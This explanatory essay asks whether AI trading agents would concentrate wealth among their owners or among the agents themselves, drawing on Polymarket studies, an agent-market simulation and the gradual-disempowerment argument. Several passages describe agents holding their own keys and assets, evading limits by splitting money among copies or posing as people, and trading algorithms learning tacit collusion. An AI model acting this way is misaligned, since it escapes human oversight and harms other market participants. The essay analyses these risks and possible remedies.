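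Suppose Ben and Ana live in the same town, and Ben becomes very rich because he has the best trading agent in the country. The town is less equal, but the government can tax Ben, people can sue him, and his heirs will eventually divide his fortune. If instead only the agent has the key to the money, Ben may be no richer than Ana, and no person decides what the money is used for.

Wealth can concentrate among the owners of agents without any change in the law, because an agent that trades under delegated authority already passes its profits to its principal. For wealth to concentrate among the agents themselves, they would need legal title to assets or at least control of the cryptographic keys to them. A ban on AI personhood would therefore not limit the fortune of an owner like Ben.

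### What makes a fortune grow

When a contract is underpriced, the fastest bot can buy all that is on offer before the others reach it, so a bot that is only slightly faster can take most of the profit. This is one reason a few accounts took so much of the arbitrage profit on Polymarket.

Spending on computing favours large traders because research costs the same however much one bets on the result. If $1,000 of computing reveals a 2 per cent gain, a trader with $10,000 loses $800 and a trader with $1 million makes $19,000. Copying also favours large traders, because the owner of an agent can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing, whereas a shopkeeper who expands has to hire managers, who want good salaries and may leave to become competitors.

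An independent agent could use all of these advantages as well as Ben could. It could also reinvest more, because it only has to pay its running costs, while Ben spends much of his income on himself.

Shared models make owners more equal in one way, since they can rent the same model. But they all pay the developer, which could also keep its best model for its own trading. Among independent agents, a shared model could hide concentrated wealth. A thousand copies with the same goals might each hold $10,000 but act together like a single owner of $10 million.

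### Why 15 per cent is hard to keep up

If Ana and Ben each invest $100, and Ana's money grows at 5 per cent a year while Ben's grows at 15 per cent, Ana has $163 after ten years and Ben has $405. Ben then holds 71 per cent of their combined wealth.

An independent agent could accumulate more wealth than an equally skilled human trader because it has no living expenses. Suppose Ben and an agent each start with $100 and earn 15 per cent a year, after deducting the agent's computing bill. Ben spends two-thirds of his return on living and reinvests the rest, while the agent reinvests everything. After ten years, Ben has $163 and the agent has $405.

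Percentage returns usually fall as capital grows. As in the prediction-market examples, large orders move the price, and a trader can win only what others lose. Other traders also copy strategies that work. If an agent can earn 15 per cent a year on its first $10,000 but nothing on any additional money, it makes $1,500 every year. After ten years it has $25,000, compared with $40,456 if it could reinvest its profits at the same rate.

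Large traders on Polymarket seem to deal with this limit by buying slowly. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed wallets it had identified as possible "smart money" for about a week in October 2026. Additions to existing positions made up 55.3 per cent of the recorded activity, and new positions 11.5 per cent. A trader trying to avoid moving the price would add to positions gradually, but so would one who kept getting good news.

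If an agent had more money than its best trades could absorb, it could invest the surplus in ordinary shares, but the surplus would grow only about as fast as other investors' money.

### Who wins on Polymarket

Trading on Polymarket is already very concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1 per cent of wallets account for 79.2 per cent of financial participation. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every wallet trades the same amount and close to 1 if one wallet does all the trading, is 0.962. These figures measure how much people trade, not how much they win. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* points out that people can share a wallet or use several. If large traders use several wallets each, the true concentration is higher.

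The best evidence on profits comes from *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung. According to The Jerusalem Post, they analysed about $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. They classed about 3.1 per cent of accounts as skilled traders and 0.1 per cent as market makers, which post offers for others to accept. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that the two groups together took more than 30 per cent of all profits, so the skilled traders' own share was smaller than that.

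TodayOnChain's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority, and everyone else funds their gains* reports that the researchers used a sign-randomisation test to separate skill from luck. Such a test replays an account's trades many times, randomly reversing which side the account took. An account that made $5,000 looks skilled if hardly any of the random versions made as much, but looks lucky if a fifth of them did.

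Only 12 per cent of the most profitable accounts on Polymarket counted as skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. Most large fortunes there may therefore owe more to luck than to a lasting advantage, and gains from luck don't reliably continue. But some traders do have a lasting advantage. When the researchers tested the skilled accounts on data they hadn't used to select them, 44 per cent still counted as skilled, compared with 3 per cent among all accounts.

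According to crypto.news, the study also flagged 1,950 suspected insiders, whose accounts opened shortly before an event and became inactive afterward. Per dollar, they moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders. An agent couldn't copy their success with more computing power, because it would need someone to leak the information.

The study's categories separate skilled accounts from lucky ones, so they don't show how much money went to automated accounts. *Beyond Profit Rankings* uses a week of data in which 971 wallets made 3,380,953 purchases and sales, an average of more than 400 a day per wallet. People could hardly do that by hand, so at least some of these wallets were probably automated. But a few very busy wallets could account for most of the total, and many trading bots follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents. The skilled accounts are good evidence that trading profits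 concentrate, but they provide little evidence on whether AI agents earn those profits and none on whether agents keep them.

### Trade between agents in a test market

Agents trading with one another don't always become more unequal. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated job market called Diagon, with 25 agents from five model families. Each agent starts with $1 and receives two tasks a round, such as writing code or looking up data, which it must offer to the other agents. They bid for the work, and the agent offering the task picks a bid, inspects the result and pays 50 to 100 per cent of the price. The payment appears on both agents' records. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves and the richest produces a successor, which inherits its model and skills but not its reputation.

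In the comparison version, agents do all their own tasks. Trade made wealth more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 after 24 rounds, compared with 0.42 without trade. This is probably because an agent with the wrong skills for a task could hire one with the right skills. In an early version of the experiment, with three repeats instead of the later ten, trade made the distribution of work less equal. The Gini coefficient for contracts was 0.39 with trade and 0.28 without, because a few good agents won many of the jobs. The agents that hired them still gained enough to narrow the gap in wealth.

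Diagon leaves out the strongest force behind concentration, which is the use of wealth to gain more wealth. Each agent received two tasks a round however rich it was, so it couldn't use its savings to take on more clients or buy another agent's business. Twenty-four rounds is also a short time for compounding. Inequality among agents can also differ from inequality among the people who own them. If Ben owned 13 of the 25 agents and twelve other people owned one each, he would have 52 per cent of the wealth even if every agent had the same amount.

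### How trading algorithms learned to hold back

Traders can also take more from everyone else by not competing with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two algorithms have access to an asset's true value. The other participants are a trader who buys and sells at random, investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets it.

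A simplified version of their market shows what the algorithms could gain. In this version, a share is worth $12 more than its starting price, every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1, and both algorithms pay the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
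| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both algorithms earn more when they both limit their orders, but each can earn more still by buying more while the other holds back. The simulated algorithms had no instructions to cooperate and couldn't communicate. They learned by trial and error using Q-learning, in which each algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and found that, across a wide range of conditions, the algorithms ended up with profits above the competitive level.

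They reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell from the last price whether one of them had bought too much. If so, both traded aggressively for a while before holding back again. In the example, A gains $225 by buying too much but loses $200 in each round of competition that follows, so two such rounds make it unprofitable.

With a lot of random trading, the price no longer showed who had done what, but the algorithms still avoided large orders because they had learned badly. When a large order lost heavily by chance, the algorithm underestimated its value and seldom tried it again, so the error was never corrected. When a large order won by chance, the algorithm overestimated its value but kept using it, which corrected the error. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices became less accurate and other participants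 found it harder to trade at a good price.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these algorithms had neither an agreement nor any intent. This matters legally because, as Dou and colleagues themselves say, enforcement depends on finding communication or shared intent, so this behaviour largely escapes it. But other traders lose the same money whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

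The experiment is good evidence that algorithms can learn to share a market without instructions, but real markets differ from it in important ways. Its main version had only two informed traders, and the effect weakened as their number grew. No new trader could enter to take the profits they passed up. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behaviour stabilised, although a firm could train them in a simulated market first. They were also much simpler than language models, which might reach an understanding faster or break it more often. If such behaviour spread to real markets, the profits would normally go to the algorithms' owners, so the danger is mainly that wealth would become concentrated among those owners.

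### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. Institutions serve people partly because voters and customers deliberately steer them, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders.

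States that live on oil revenue can pay for an army and keep powerful families loyal without taxing the public, and they tend to listen to the public less. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on many more countries.

Suppose wages in a country total $600 billion and are taxed at 30 per cent, while income from capital totals $400 billion and is taxed at 20 per cent. Workers then provide $180 billion of the government's $260 billion in revenue, or 69 per cent. Now suppose AI doubles the size of the economy, but wages fall to $100 billion while income from capital rises to $1,900 billion. At the same tax rates, the government collects $410 billion, and only 7 per cent of it comes from workers. The government can afford much better schools, but it has less reason to build them because so little of its revenue depends on workers.

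The same process could weaken the usual defences. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to pass laws against the practice. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People might become richer in absolute terms and still lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

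All of this could happen while humans owned every agent. Kulveit and colleagues mention only briefly that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but agent-owned wealth would make the problem worse. If people own the capital in the example, the government still depends on those owners for revenue, and much of the $1,900 billion goes to people who want houses and food. If agents own it, the government depends on agents for revenue, and companies have more reason to build what agents want to buy. Agents that could easily move their money abroad would also have a strong bargaining position over taxes.

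### Whether owners, taxes and competition would be enough

Optimists reply that people can keep control of wealth they don't produce. Ben doesn't have to understand his agent's trades to decide how to spend the profits, and governments already tax companies they couldn't run. Competition can also pass the gains to customers. If a hundred print shops use equally good agents, none can charge much more than its costs, so most of the savings go to people who buy posters.

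Norway partly supports this reply, since it has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions long before it found oil, so its example is most encouraging for countries that decide who owns and taxes AI wealth before that wealth becomes very large.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that income from capital, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt it would keep people in control. If most people live on payments from the government, the government has power over them, and they lose the power they had as taxpayers. Competition works best against the concentration of wealth among owners because it limits their profits. But it could also speed up the loss of human control, because it rewards companies that let agents decide without waiting for a person.

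The argument explains how people could lose influence, but it doesn't establish how quickly this would happen or that people wouldn't react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people lose power gradually. If progress slowed, or a visible crisis came early, voters could act while governments still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of GDP and how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which would at least show whether the process had begun.

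### Which remedy addresses which outcome

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on income from AI and restrictions on what AI systems may own. Some other remedies could be adapted from financial markets and public investment funds. Most of these remedies would affect both kinds of concentration, but limits on what agents may hold would not directly reduce owners' fortunes.

| Remedy | Wealth gathering with owners | Wealth gathering with agents | Easiest way around it |
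|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on AI income | Slows it | Slows it if the authorities can reach the money | Move the income abroad |
| Limits on what agents may hold | No direct effect | Stops it if enforced | Split the money among copies |
| Position limits | Slow it in each market | Slow it in each market | Use several accounts or markets |
| Disclosure of automated accounts | Makes it easier to see | Makes it easier to see | Pose as a person |
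| Broad human ownership of agents | Reduces it | Keeps legal title with people | Buy up other people's shares |

A yearly tax on returns slows the compounding that builds a fortune. If Ana and Ben both pay a quarter of their returns every year, her $163 becomes $145 and his $405 becomes $290. He ends up with twice as much as she does instead of two and a half times as much. A higher rate on larger incomes would narrow the gap further. Collecting the tax from Ben is fairly easy because he has a name and an address. An agent identified only by a cryptographic key may file no tax return, so the authorities might have to collect from its exchange or stablecoin issuer.

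Limits on agents' holdings would have to count copies together. Otherwise, if each agent may hold $1 million, an agent with $50 million could divide it among fifty copies. The rule could count all agents under common control as one, much as Zucca proposes for the debts of thinly funded companies. That would work when a person or company controls the copies, but it would be hard to prove that fifty independent agents were acting together. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They reason that people gain more by avoiding a rule the more profit it prevents, and that countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster.

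A position limit caps how much one trader can hold in a single market, as American regulators already do for some commodities. It could keep a rich trader from dominating the betting on one election, but not from accumulating wealth across many other markets. Such limits might still affect today's largest accounts. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* finds that only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. The cap would have to apply to people and companies rather than wallets, but Polymarket's public records identify traders only by pseudonymous addresses, as *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) notes.

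Disclosure doesn't take money from anyone, but the other rules are hard to enforce without it. Undeclared bots can be identified by how they trade. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026), a study of the crypto market Pump.fun, treats trades that bypass the market's website as probably automated. An AI agent that uses the website like a person could escape this check. Publishing too much may also discourage trade. When Liu and colleagues told the agents in Diagon which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the register of automated accounts confidential.

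Broad ownership is the only remedy in the table that would directly give more people a share of the profits. A public fund could buy shares in companies that own agents and give every adult an equal stake. If Ana owned her stake outright, the government couldn't withhold it as easily as a monthly payment, which partly answers the worry about dependence. But people who needed money would sell, and after some years Ben might own many of their stakes. The fund could prevent this by barring sales, as pension plans often do, and paying out only the income.

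Even then, millions of people with tiny stakes might leave every decision to the fund's managers, who might in turn leave them to an agent. To keep control as well as income, the owners would need the power to replace the managers and to stop the agents from spending, and the fund would have to hold the keys to the agents' accounts.
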